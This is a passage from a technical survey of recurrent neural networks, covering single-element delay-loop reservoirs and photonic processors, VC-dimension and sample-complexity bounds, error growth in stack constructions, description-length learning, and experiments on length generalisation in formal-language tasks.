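Most of these single-device networks use reservoir computing, in which the recurrent network has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the readout. This suits hardware because the weights inside the network don't have to be set precisely.

A single nonlinear element with a delay loop can replace the whole network. The element, such as a laser or an electronic circuit, sends its output into the loop, for example a long optical fibre, and receives it back after a time τ. Dividing τ into N slots of length θ = τ/N lets the loop carry N values. Each slot acts as a unit with its own value and is called a virtual unit. One trip around the loop updates all N units.

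The virtual units share one input line, so they need another way to get different input weights. The experimenter holds each input sample constant for a whole trip and multiplies it by a mask, a fixed list of N numbers that repeats on every trip. With a sample of 0.5 and the mask 1, −1, −1, 1, the element receives 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in turn. If the element responds quickly, virtual unit i follows the rule

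x_i[k] = f(G·x_i[k−1] + c·m_i·u[k]),

where u[k] is the input sample, m_i is the mask value, f is the element's response, G is the strength of the feedback, and c scales the input.

In this simple version, each virtual unit receives only its own previous value, so the units never influence one another. Shorter slots can connect them, because the element is still reacting to one slot when the next begins. If a slot lasts a fifth of the element's response time, each virtual unit keeps about 82% of the value of the unit before it. Making the loop one slot longer than the mask also connects the units, because each then receives an earlier value of its neighbour. *A Unified Framework for Reservoir Computing and Extreme Learning Machines* treats the result as equivalent, for practical purposes, to a recurrent network whose units form a ring.

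The element has to be nonlinear, as *Computing with the complex nonlinear dynamics of an optomechanical oscillator* (2026) explains. If it were linear, every virtual unit would be a weighted sum of recent inputs, and so would any output the readout computed from them.

### Spoken digits with 400 virtual units

*Polarization Lifetime as a Design Axis for Task-Adaptive Photonic Reservoir Computing* (2026) credits this scheme to Lennart Appeltant and colleagues. In 2011 they built an electronic version with 400 virtual units and tested it on 500 recordings of spoken digits. It got 0.2% of the words wrong, the same error rate that a conventional reservoir of 308 units had reached. A standard model of the inner ear had first split each recording into 86 channels, so the loop didn't work from raw sound.

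They also simulated a harder test of memory, in which the loop had to reproduce a signal that depends on its own last ten values and on a random input. The loop's error was 0.15, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. The best conventional reservoir of 100 units had scored 0.18, and a plain list of recent inputs scores 0.4. When the slots were longer than about three response times, the loop's error rose to 0.4 as well, because the virtual units were no longer connected to one another.

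The loop is slower than a network of separate units, since it handles its 400 virtual units one after another.

### The size of the delay line

Fibre is bulky, and fitting a long delay onto a chip is difficult. In *Optoelectronic Reservoir Computing with an On-Chip True-Time-Delay Element*, Murad, Watad and Karabchevsky (2026) used a chip with 1.76 metres of waveguide, a narrow channel for light, wound into eight spirals. Light takes 11.63 nanoseconds to pass through it. Their reservoir had 50 virtual units, each with a time slot of 20.48 nanoseconds, so the chip delayed the signal by only 0.57 of one slot, and electronics provided the rest of the delay. At that slot length, a purely optical loop would need about 155 metres of waveguide.

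The spirals also let through only about 0.5% of the light, which made the feedback more than 40 times weaker than in earlier systems. The network still classified all 24 test waveforms correctly and distinguished nine speakers of Japanese vowels with an error rate of 9%. These tasks probably need little memory of earlier trips around the loop, so the results don't show that such weak feedback could handle tasks that need more.

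The delay has to be long because the loop is the network's memory and has to hold the values of all 50 virtual units, however few nonlinear elements there are.

### Folding a deep network into one element

A delay reservoir cannot reproduce a network with arbitrary weights, because all its virtual units share the same feedback. Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural networks using a single neuron*, removed this restriction by giving one element several delay loops, each with a feedback strength that changes from slot to slot. The element's value x(t) follows

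x′(t) = −αx(t) + f(a(t)),  
a(t) = J(t) + b(t) + M_1(t)·x(t − τ_1) + … + M_D(t)·x(t − τ_D).

Here x′(t) is the rate of change of x, α sets how quickly the element responds, J carries the input, and b supplies the constants a layer normally adds. M_d(t) is the strength of feedback loop d, whose delay is τ_d.

For a network with L hidden layers of N units, the run has L intervals of N slots. Each interval corresponds to one layer, and its nth slot acts as that layer's nth unit. A loop with a delay of N slots connects each unit to the unit in the same position in the previous layer, and shorter or longer loops connect units in different positions. The next table shows which unit of the previous layer each loop reaches when N = 3.

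| Delay in slots | Unit 1 receives | Unit 2 receives | Unit 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unit 3 | off | off |
| 2 | unit 2 | unit 3 | off |
| 3 | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 |
| 4 | off | unit 1 | unit 2 |
| 5 | off | off | unit 1 |

Each of the nine possible connections appears once, and its weight is the feedback strength of that loop in that slot. "Off" means that the strength is set to 0 because the loop would otherwise connect units in the wrong layers. Each loop supplies one diagonal of the weight matrix, so fully connecting layers of N units takes 2N − 1 loops, or 199 for layers of 100 units. Adding layers increases the running time but not the number of loops.

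If the slots are long compared with the element's response time, x settles at f(a)/α in each slot, and the system computes the same function as an ordinary feedforward network. Shorter slots make the computation faster, but part of each value carries over into the next slot. In most of their tests, Stelzer and colleagues used slots half as long as the response time, so about 61% of each value carried over.

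They trained the weights on a conventional computer using back-propagation, the standard method of working backwards through a network to find how each weight affects the error. The training had to account for the carry-over between slots. When they ignored it, training worked well only if each slot lasted at least four response times.

The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly. The network had two hidden layers for the first two tasks and three for the others.

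| Task | 50 units per layer | 400 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Photographs in 20 groups (CIFAR-100) | 29.4 | 35.4 |

The 50-unit networks had all 99 possible loops, while the 400-unit networks had 100 of a possible 799. A separate test, removing noise from pictures of clothing, needed only five loops. Stelzer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies are far from the best available. They describe an optical version made from standard telecommunications parts, but they solved the equations numerically instead of building the device. The results therefore show that the equations can classify images, but not that a physical loop would stay accurate enough to do so.

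### Switching between fixed layers

Changing every weight in every slot requires fast modulators. In many physical networks, however, the weights change slowly. Resetting an array of magnetic memory devices, for example, can take tens of microseconds. Tsuchiyama and colleagues therefore propose to build a few sets of weights, leave them unchanged during a run, and switch quickly between them. The hidden state follows

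h[t+1] = αh[t] + f(V·x[t] + W[t]·h[t] + b[t]),

where α is now the share of the old state that the network adds back, V contains the input weights, and W[t] and b[t] cycle through K fixed sets over S steps. With K = 1 this is an ordinary recurrent network, and with K = S every layer has its own weights. In between, the network reuses each set several times and needs only one set of activation devices.

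Tsuchiyama and colleagues simulated this design on the house-number images, with 64 units and 12 steps. The error fell quickly with the first few extra sets of weights and then more slowly. But going from one set to 12 also increased the hidden layer's parameters from 4,160 to 49,920, so this comparison does not show that switching uses parameters more efficiently. When the task was to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, the improvement stopped at about six sets.

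A second experiment divided roughly 33,000 hidden-layer parameters among one to eight layers, using one layer of 192 units, two layers of 128, and so on up to eight layers of 64. A single wide layer, repeated a few times, did best. It had 11 to 14% more parameters than the alternatives, because the layer widths did not divide the total evenly, and this may explain part of its lead. Tsuchiyama and colleagues conclude that their design beats ordinary recurrent networks with equally many parameters, but a single repeated layer is an ordinary recurrent network, so this result is evidence against that conclusion.

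The case for repetition is stronger. Going through two or three sets of weights several times gave better results than using each set once, without adding parameters, but too many repetitions made the results worse. Switching between sets therefore seems most useful when the hardware already limits the size of each layer.

*ReLaX-Net* is entirely a numerical study and lists a physical version as a next step. In related hardware work, *Time-multiplexed Weight Sharing of Photonic Neural Networks* (Zhang, Doris and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a way of sharing weights over time in silicon photonic networks that needed 6.6 times fewer weight changes, with no loss of accuracy.

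### A programmable chip with two loops

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated time-synthetic photonic processor with programmable network topology*, built a chip on which pulses of light circulate in two loops of slightly different lengths. The pulses in the shorter loop gain 97 picoseconds on the others with each trip, so every pulse mixes with a different partner each time it reaches a shared beam splitter. The time slots act as units, and all of them use the same splitter and two phase modulators. Changing the pulse timing and the modulator signals turns the same chip into a different network.

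As a recurrent network, the chip predicted the next price of Tesla or Apple shares from the previous 16 prices. This took 13.3 nanoseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds on a conventional processor. The predictions followed the real prices with a slight delay, as would a forecast that just repeated the last price, so the experiment is better evidence of the chip's speed than of its ability to forecast. The chip's recurrent part is linear, because the pulses only add up and change phase as they circulate.

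Some light is lost on every trip. When the signal becomes too weak, Wu and colleagues measure the pulses and encode their values in new pulses. *A scalable and programmable optical neural network in a time-synthetic dimension* (2025) describes a related system that amplifies the light in the loops instead.

### Where the schedule and the weights come from

A single nonlinear element can replace hundreds only with the help of other equipment. In Murad and colleagues' reservoir, a waveform generator supplied the masked input, and a separate clock kept it synchronised with the measurements. According to *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026), single-element reservoirs generally need input and output weights that change faster than the signal itself. The feedback stays constant, however, so if the masked signal counts as the input, the recurrent part of a delay reservoir is a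 network with fixed weights.

To make its own mask, such a network would also need a clock made of units. A simple ring clock for 50 slots has 50 units, the same number of units that the delay loop replaced.

The folded-in-time network depends much more on outside equipment. A fully connected version with three hidden layers of 400 units would replace 1,200 nonlinear elements with one, but it would need 799 loops. Something would also have to store the 320,000 weights between the hidden layers and send 400 of them to the modulators in every slot. While a fixed recurrent network uses the same matrix A and constants b at every update, the folded network computes

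h ← f(A[t]h + b[t]),

with a new A[t] and b[t] from outside for each layer. One element can therefore reproduce any feedforward network, without the limit that a small number of fixed weights imposes.

The design of Tsuchiyama and colleagues needs much less from outside, because its weights stay fixed during a run and an external signal only selects which set to use. A fixed recurrent network could do without that signal if its K layers formed a ring, each feeding the next. It would have as many weights between units as their design, but K times as many units.

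## What does the existence of a construction imply about learning?

Siegelmann and Sontag proved that suitable weights exist for every computable function. A trained network will compute the function only if three other conditions hold. The training examples have to distinguish that function from the others the network could compute. The training method has to reach suitable weights from its starting point. And because training only gets close to any particular set of weights, the network has to compute the function even when its weights are slightly off.

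### Counting examples with the VC dimension

The usual measure of how much data a class of models needs is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label yes or no in every possible way. For example, one class contains the rule "yes if x is above c" for every number c. Some of these rules label the number 5 yes and others label it no, so the class can label one input in both ways. But no rule labels a smaller number yes and a larger one no, so the class can't label two inputs in every way, and its VC dimension is 1.

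If a class of models can fit every possible labeling of a set of inputs, a good fit on that set is no evidence about the next input. In the worst case, the number of examples a learner needs is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With d = 100, an error rate of 1% requires on the order of 10,000 examples. The formula applies when some model in the class gives the right answers and the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs.

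For a recurrent network, the VC dimension can depend on the length T of the input as well as on the number of weights. Dasgupta and Sontag's *Sample Complexity for Learning Recurrent Perceptron Mappings* studies the simplest case, a network of n linear units whose output is the sign of a weighted sum of all T inputs. The recurrence restricts these T weights, because after the first n, each is a fixed combination of the n before it. With one unit, for example, the weights could be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For long inputs, the VC dimension lies roughly between (n/2) log₂ T and 8n log₂ T. With ten units and a million inputs, that is between 100 and 1,600, compared with a million for a classifier with a separate weight for each input.

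Dasgupta and Sontag also proved that, for a fixed number of units, a polynomial-time algorithm can find weights that fit the examples. So when such weights exist for these networks, they can also be learned.

In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Koiran and Sontag extended the analysis to nonlinear units. The table gives their bounds for networks with w weights, omitting constant factors. The lower bounds apply to the worst arrangement of connections.

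| Activation function | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w log T | w log T |
| Hard threshold | w log(T/w) | w² + w log(wT) |
| Nonlinear polynomial | wT | wT |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as the saturated-linear function | wT | w²T |
| Standard sigmoid | wT | w⁴T² |

The lower limit of wT comes from a network that stores the labels as digits. Suppose there are four inputs, each a row of 0s with a single 1 in a different position, and the labels should be no, yes, yes, no. One unit starts with the binary fraction 0.0110. The network doubles this value at every step and removes the digit that moves past the point, so the nth digit is in front at step n. When the input's 1 arrives, a gate sends the front digit to the output. Any other labelling only requires a different starting value. By Koiran and Sontag's count, a network of 16 weights can label 1,000 inputs of length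 1,002 in every possible way.

This network reads its digits the way a Turing-machine simulation reads its tape. The same operations that make a small network universal also let it memorise arbitrary answers. Hard-threshold units cannot store a long string of digits, and if their inputs are also binary, the VC dimension has an upper bound that does not depend on T.

### How much data long runs really need

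A small amount of noise makes the number of examples needed for learning almost independent of sequence length. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2023) studies sigmoid networks that add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each unit's output and average the final answer over the noise. For a network with w weights running for T steps, the number of examples needed grows at least like wT without noise, but at most like w log(T/σ) with it, apart from smaller factors. With 10,000 weights, a million steps and σ = 10^−7, wT is ten billion, while w log₂(T/σ) is about 430,000.

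Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that limited precision should have the same effect, since noise smaller than the rounding error makes no practical difference. A counting argument supports this. If each of 10,000 weights has 32 bits, there are at most 2^320,000 different networks. Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d networks, so the VC dimension is at most 320,000, however long the networks run.

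This count depends only on the number of digits in the weights (and in the starting state, if that is also trained), not on how many digits the hidden state develops during a run. Siegelmann and Sontag's simulations use short weights such as 4 and 1/4 and start from zero, so a class limited to short weights still contains them. Lack of data is therefore not the main obstacle to learning such a network, at least for test inputs similar to the training inputs.

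The number of examples needed to learn a rule also depends on whether they show the intermediate steps. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, analysed a fixed rule that adds one token at a time to a sequence and gives its answer after T steps. Let D be the VC dimension of the class of one-step rules. If the learner sees only inputs and final answers, a number of examples proportional to DT is always enough. For some classes, any learner given fewer than DT/2 such examples will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time on some rule in the class. If the examples include all the intermediate tokens, the number needed grows only like D log T.

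Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, improved the second result by proving that with visible steps, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. They also showed that with final answers only, almost every growth rate between constant and proportional to T, such as √T, occurs for some class of rules.

Using the same rule at every step is essential. If each step had its own rule, the learner would need data in proportion to T even with every step visible. With one shared rule, each visible step is another example of that rule. Visible steps also make learning computationally easier. Joshi and colleagues show that an algorithm that can efficiently find a rule fitting single steps can also learn efficiently from complete runs, but not necessarily from final answers alone. Recurrent networks are usually trained in the harder setting, because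 their training data rarely specify what the hidden state should be.

### What ten pops do to an error

Even with enough data, training has to find weights that are accurate enough. Each pop of the base-4 stack multiplies the stored value by 4, along with any error in it, so after ten pops the error is 4^10 = 1,048,576 times as large.

Suppose a stack contains a long row of 1s, so its value is almost exactly 1. The table shows how far the value falls below 1 in two cases. In the first, the stack starts 0.000001 too low and all the weights are exact. In the second, the stack starts exact but the pop weight is 3.999999 instead of 4. Both columns assume the network keeps reading the top symbol as 1.

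| Pops | Stack starts 0.000001 too low | Pop weight is 3.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.262 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 0.350 |

In the first case, the value after nine pops is below 3/4, which is the minimum for a stack with a 1 on top. In the second case, the value is 0.65 after ten pops, and the reading unit gives σ(4 × 0.65 − 2) = 0.6. This output is neither 0 nor 1, so the additive gates that receive it stop working correctly.

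Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight by a small multiple of the gradient, the weight's effect on the error. In this example, a small change to the pop weight changes the stack value after ten pops by about 350,000 times as much. If that value is off by 0.01 and the training error is half the square of that difference, the gradient is about 3,500. A typical step size of 0.001 would then change the weight by 3.5, turning 4 into 0.5 or 7.5. This is the exploding gradient problem. Pushes cause the opposite, the vanishing gradient problem, because ten pushes shrink the effect of an earlier error by a factor of about a million.

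Engineers often limit the size of each training step. This prevents the jump from 4 to 0.5, but the pop weight still has to be within about 0.0000004 of 4 to keep the error below 1/8 after ten pops.

Other encodings can't avoid the problem entirely. Ten binary symbols have 1,024 combinations, and if one unit has to represent each combination as a different value between 0 and 1, at least two of these values are less than 0.001 apart. To give clearly different outputs for those two, the network has to magnify the difference about a thousand times. Any network that stores many symbols in one bounded value has to be very sensitive to small differences in that value at some point in the run.

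### Stacks that correct their errors

The alternative is to store every symbol separately. Stogin, Mali and Giles describe a neural stack that does this in *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine with finite precision and time* (2024), first released as *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020). The stack's push and pop operations are differentiable, which gradient descent requires, but only approximate. Stogin and colleagues prove that, for suitable parameters, the stack remains close to an exact one after any number of operations.

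A steep sigmoid can correct errors in separately stored symbols at every step, much as a saturated-linear unit corrects noisy bits. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 1/2))) turns 0.9 into 0.9997 and 0.1 into 0.0003. This doesn't work for the base-4 stack, because every value inside its permitted ranges might be a valid stack, so errors within those ranges are indistinguishable from data.

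A recurrent network connected to the stable stack can simulate any pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with one stack. An extended version simulates Turing machines in real time, and Stogin and colleagues simulate a universal Turing machine with only seven units of limited precision. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (Mali, Kifer and Giles, 2023) gives a related design with 13 units, whose connections multiply several values. It simulates any Turing machine in real time with bounded weights and finite precision.

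At fixed precision the tape needs storage outside the units, like the growing memory modules of Chung and Siegelmann, so these unit counts are not comparable with Siegelmann and Sontag's 1,058. Stability removes one obstacle to learning, because a range of nearby weights works and doesn't have to shrink as the run gets longer, but it doesn't show that training will find suitable parameters.

### The share of weights that run a program

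The size of this range matters much more in a Bayesian account of learning. The learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior. It raises the probability of weights that predict the data well and lowers the rest, then averages the predictions of all the networks in proportion to their probabilities. For this learner to succeed, suitable weights must exist and also make up a large enough share of the prior.

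Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, calculates what this share implies. SLT is singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in neural networks. AIT is algorithmic information theory, in which an ideal learner considers all computer programs and favours short ones.

Suppose that a prior gives equal probability to every string of 1,000 bits and a machine runs each string as a program. If a program uses only the first 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 of the 2^1000 strings run that program, and its probability is 2^−100. A program that uses 200 bits has a probability of only 2^−200. Shorter programs are therefore more probable, even though all strings are equally probable.

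For networks, Bushnaq assumes a uniform prior over weights in a box, with each weight between −L/2 and L/2. Choose any weights w* in the box as a reference, and a tolerance ε. Let V be the share of the box in which the networks' predictions match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. Then, after N examples,

Bayesian learner's total error ≤ total error of w* + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

All the errors are in bits, and they are larger when the learner gave less probability to the correct labels. In the proof, the learner averages over the whole box, so its average is at least V times the average over the matching networks alone. Each matching network is at most Nε bits worse than w*.

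If V = 2^−1,000, ε = 0.001 and N is a million, the learner does at most 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits worse than w* in total, or 0.002 bits per example. Unlike the VC results, this bound holds even if later inputs differ greatly from earlier ones. But V includes only networks that match w* on all possible inputs, even those that never occur.

The constructions matter because they could show that V is not too small. Suppose a network can emulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, fixing the emulator's weights takes E bits, and other weights store the program. If unused weights can have any value, every K-bit program has a share of at least about 2^−(K+E). The learner then predicts almost as well as any short program that fits the limits. With K = 1,000, E = 10,000 and the same ε and N as before, it loses at most 0.012 bits per example.

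### Can the network really emulate the machine?

Bushnaq proves the bound in terms of V, but the step from emulation to a lower limit on V is still a conjecture, which Bushnaq thinks is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A family of polynomials also meets the proof's definition of a network, and there is no reason to expect polynomials to behave like programs. Recurrent networks and transformers with a chain of thought are better candidates because they can emulate a machine with limited time and memory. Bushnaq first thought this ability would be enough, but proving that for transformers was harder than expected.

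The difficulty is the unused weights. A machine running a string of program bits never reads the unused part, but all of a network's weights act at every step, so a spare unit can disturb the computation unless other weights keep it switched off. In Bushnaq's attempts, each bit of the program took up more than one bit's worth of weights. If each took ten, the guarantee above would weaken from 0.012 to 0.021 bits lost per example, but it would still be useful.

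The base-4 stack is a bad starting point for this argument because longer runs need a more precise pop weight. If the weight can be anywhere between −8 and 8, only about one value in 22 million is accurate enough for ten pops, so specifying it takes 24 bits. Each further pop adds two bits, so twenty pops take 44. E, the number of bits needed to specify the emulator, therefore grows with the length of the longest run, and these figures cover only one weight. In a stable construction, the tolerance can stay the same however long the run is.

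The program example shows that even a uniform prior favors short programs, because they leave more bits free and so take up more of the prior. The same argument applies to networks only if their unused weights are really free, which Bushnaq has not proved.

Another objection is that program length may not be the most important quantity when weights are real numbers. In singular learning theory, the share of weights with an average error below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With N training examples, it is best to choose ε in proportion to 1/N, and specifying weights that accurate takes about λ log₂ N bits. For λ = 100 and a million examples, this is about 2,000 bits. An emulator can at best give an upper limit on λ, since the network may have ways to make the same predictions that take far fewer bits to specify. Program length would then limit how badly the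 learner can do but not determine what it does.

For the same reason, the bound implies only that the network predicts almost as well as the program, not that it runs the program. The bound also has little value unless some program within the time and memory limits predicts the data well. Bushnaq observes that such a program seems to exist for many practical problems but has no explanation for why.

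### What the Bayesian argument leaves out

Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights rather than averaging over all of them, and Bushnaq's bound doesn't cover this process. Suitable weights can take up a reasonable share of the box without being near that path.

A version of the parity problem shows how different the two methods can be. Each input has 100 random bits, and the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of them. A network can easily represent the solution, for example with 100 stored bits that control which inputs reach a parity circuit. There are 2^100 possible subsets, and each example rules out about half of the remaining ones, so a Bayesian learner that considers all of them needs only slightly more than 100 examples.

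Gradient descent needs partial success to guide it, and there is none when the task is to learn the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Every wrong subset gives the right answer for exactly half of all inputs, even if it differs from the correct one by a single bit. A small change in the weights therefore gives almost no indication of which subset is correct.

Even when the objective clearly favours a hand-built solution, training may not find it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used an objective that adds the number of bits needed to describe a transformer to the number needed to correct its predictions. They chose a suitable prior instead of a uniform one so that the weights for the unused part of the program add no bits, and a program of K bits needs only K bits plus a constant. Their proof also requires all layers to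 share weights, since otherwise the number of weights to describe would grow with the running time.

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on ordinary parity, with no hidden subset. A hand-built transformer took about 870 bits to describe and got every longer test string right. A transformer trained from random weights with the same objective took 2.8 million bits and got only 60% of those strings right, although it made no mistakes on the training data. The hand-built solution scored much better on the objective, so the problem was the optimiser. In a simpler test, they found a possible cause. The hand-built solution needs weights in several tight clusters, but during training the prior collapsed into a single cluster.

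### What follows in each direction

Training only chooses among the functions that an architecture can compute, so an impossibility result applies to every training method. If a linear recurrent network has fixed precision and factors between 0 and 1, no optimiser, dataset or amount of computing power can make it solve parity for strings of every length. This limit can be avoided only by changing one of the theorem's assumptions, for instance by allowing negative factors or requiring correct answers only up to a certain length.

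The lower bounds on how much data is needed also apply to every learner, but they describe the worst case. For each learner, some function in the class is difficult, though the one someone wants to learn may not be. Even a class with an enormous VC dimension can contain functions that can be learned from a few examples.

Showing that a network can perform a computation does not constrain what training will produce. Gradient descent may miss the construction, find a different solution that works equally well, or find one that works only on inputs like those in the training data. But a construction provides weights that an engineer can install or use as a starting point, as Shaw and colleagues did with their hand-built transformer.

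## What do trained recurrent networks learn to do?

Experimenters usually train a network on short inputs and test it on longer ones. A network that has only approximated the rule tends to fail this test, while one that has learned a step it can repeat keeps working. Researchers call this success on longer inputs length generalisation. It is the closest practical counterpart to the proofs, in which one set of weights works for inputs of every length.

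### Counting a's and b's

A common test is the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains every string of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. One counter is enough to recognise it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained two kinds of network on strings with n up to 100. One was an LSTM. The other was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM in which one gate z does the work of both the input gate and the forget gate:

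new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate.

An LSTM can count by opening its input and forget gates together. A GRU can only average the old value with a candidate between −1 and 1, so its values never leave that range. A single GRU unit with fixed precision therefore can't count without limit.

The trained networks differed as the theory predicts. An LSTM with ten units was correct for n up to 256, and its memory cells clearly contained a counter. A GRU of the same size began accepting strings with one extra b once n exceeded 38, well within the training range. When trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 50, the LSTM used two counters and was correct for n up to 100.

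The LSTM had learned the right mechanism, but its weights were slightly off. It failed beyond 256 because its gates were never completely open. Suppose each a adds 0.99 to the counter and each b subtracts only 0.98. After 50 of each, the counter is at 0.5 instead of 0, halfway to the value that means one more b is due. By the same calculation, failure at about 256 corresponds to a mismatch of only 0.002 per pair. Beyond 256, the LSTM did start to accept strings with one extra b.

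### When the right weights lose

Longer training would not necessarily remove such small errors, because the usual training objectives do not favour the exact solution, as Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM with three memory cells by hand that was right on aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 1,500. The best LSTM they trained, using strings up to n = 21 for training and from n = 22 to 71 for validation, made its first mistake at n = 73.

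The hand-built weights were not at an optimum of the standard objective, so a network with worse answers on long strings could get a better training score. A finite set of examples always has accidental patterns. For example, if strings with n = 4 are slightly too common, a network can reduce its training error by giving them slightly too much probability. Penalties on large weights didn't solve the problem, because a small weight can still encode a lot of information in its digits.

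The exact solution did become an optimum when the objective was the total description length of the network and the corrections to its predictions, as in Shaw and colleagues' work on transformers. Each weight is a fraction, and simple fractions such as 1/10 take fewer bits than complicated ones such as 1117/50,000. The objective therefore jumps up and down with tiny changes in a weight, so it is unsuitable for gradient descent.

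Lan, Geyer and colleagues had already used this objective with a genetic algorithm in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). They started with 125,000 random networks and, for 25,000 generations, copied the better ones with small random changes. Some of the resulting networks were so small that the researchers could prove them correct for inputs of every length.

One of these networks adds binary numbers. It learned from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, and receives one bit of each number at a time, x and y, starting with the lowest. It computes

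s = x + y + c  
c ← ⌊s/2⌋  
output = s − 2c,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The value of c from one step is the carry in the next. The network reuses one carry unit at every position, as the hand-built adder does. The best conventionally trained recurrent network reached 79.4% accuracy on larger numbers.

The network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ also reuses a unit. One counter falls by 1 for every a and rises by 1 for every b, so it returns to its starting value when the two numbers match. Another falls by 1/3 for every a or b and rises by 2/3 for every c, so the network doesn't need a separate counter for the b's. The same unit counts different things at different times, but the incoming symbol determines which, so the network needs no clock.

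The search failed on strings with two kinds of nested brackets, which require a stack. Lan and colleagues had built a 23-unit network for the task by hand, which stores the stack as the base-3 digits of a single number. This network scored better on the objective than the one the search found (147,804 bits against 148,497, where lower is better). They suspect that a partial stack doesn't help, so the search can't reach a complete one through a series of small improvements.

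A newer experiment separates the choice of objective from the difficulty of the search. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) continued training networks that already solved their tasks. The table shows the percentage by which the final networks' test error exceeded the theoretical minimum. L1 penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2 penalizes their squares.

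| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The negative value arises because the test set is finite. Using description length as the objective also shrank the network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431. In these tests, a genetic algorithm could change the whole network. When it could change only the weights, the gaps on three simpler counting tasks were at most 1.3% for every objective, so much of the damage in the table may come from adding unnecessary units. But gradient descent also made correct networks worse on those tasks, with or without a penalty, so training that starts at a hand-built solution may not stay there.

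### Matching the memory to the task

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested many more architectures and tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. A finite automaton is enough for the lowest level, the next level requires a stack, and the level above that requires a tape about as long as the input. The researchers trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. Two of the architectures were recurrent networks connected to an external stack or tape.

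The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten training runs. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks.

| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Repeating a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
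| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sorting | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Addition is much harder here than for the three-unit adder because the two numbers arrive one after the other, so the network has to store the first. LSTMs did well at sorting because sorting only requires counting how often each symbol occurs. The number of steps in multiplication grows with the square of the input length, but these networks perform only one update per symbol, so even the network with a tape failed. The transformers answered in a single pass, without a chain of thought.

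More training data did not help architectures with the wrong kind of memory, even when they fitted the training data perfectly. These results do not rule out the existence of suitable weights. A network that works at length 500 could also fail at 5,000. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with length even on some tasks they counted as solved, probably because small numerical errors accumulated.

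Delétang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of some of the trained networks. In a simple recurrent network trained on parity, these states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer and the last symbol. They note that two states should be enough in principle, and they attribute the other two to the symmetry of the problem. A more basic reason for extra states is that a single additive layer cannot update parity in one step without splitting states. The four clusters match the hand-built network that splits both states by the last symbol.

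### Tracking a changing state

In newer models, how well a network tracks a changing state depends heavily on its update rule, as the experiments on parity and on following arrows between points showed. In a 2026 experiment by Merrill and colleagues, linear models also differed from one another. The networks had to keep track of the product of a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices whose entries were −1, 0 or 1. After training on 70,000 examples of up to 100 matrices each, the nonlinear network and two linear ones, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet, remained almost perfect on up to 300 matrices. Mamba, which is also linear, was much less accurate, and the transformer's accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. At each update, Mamba multiplies each stored value by a separate factor, while RWKV-7 and DeltaNet also mix the values with one another, as matrix multiplication requires. The theory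 predicts this difference, although each comparison also depends on how easy the models are to train.

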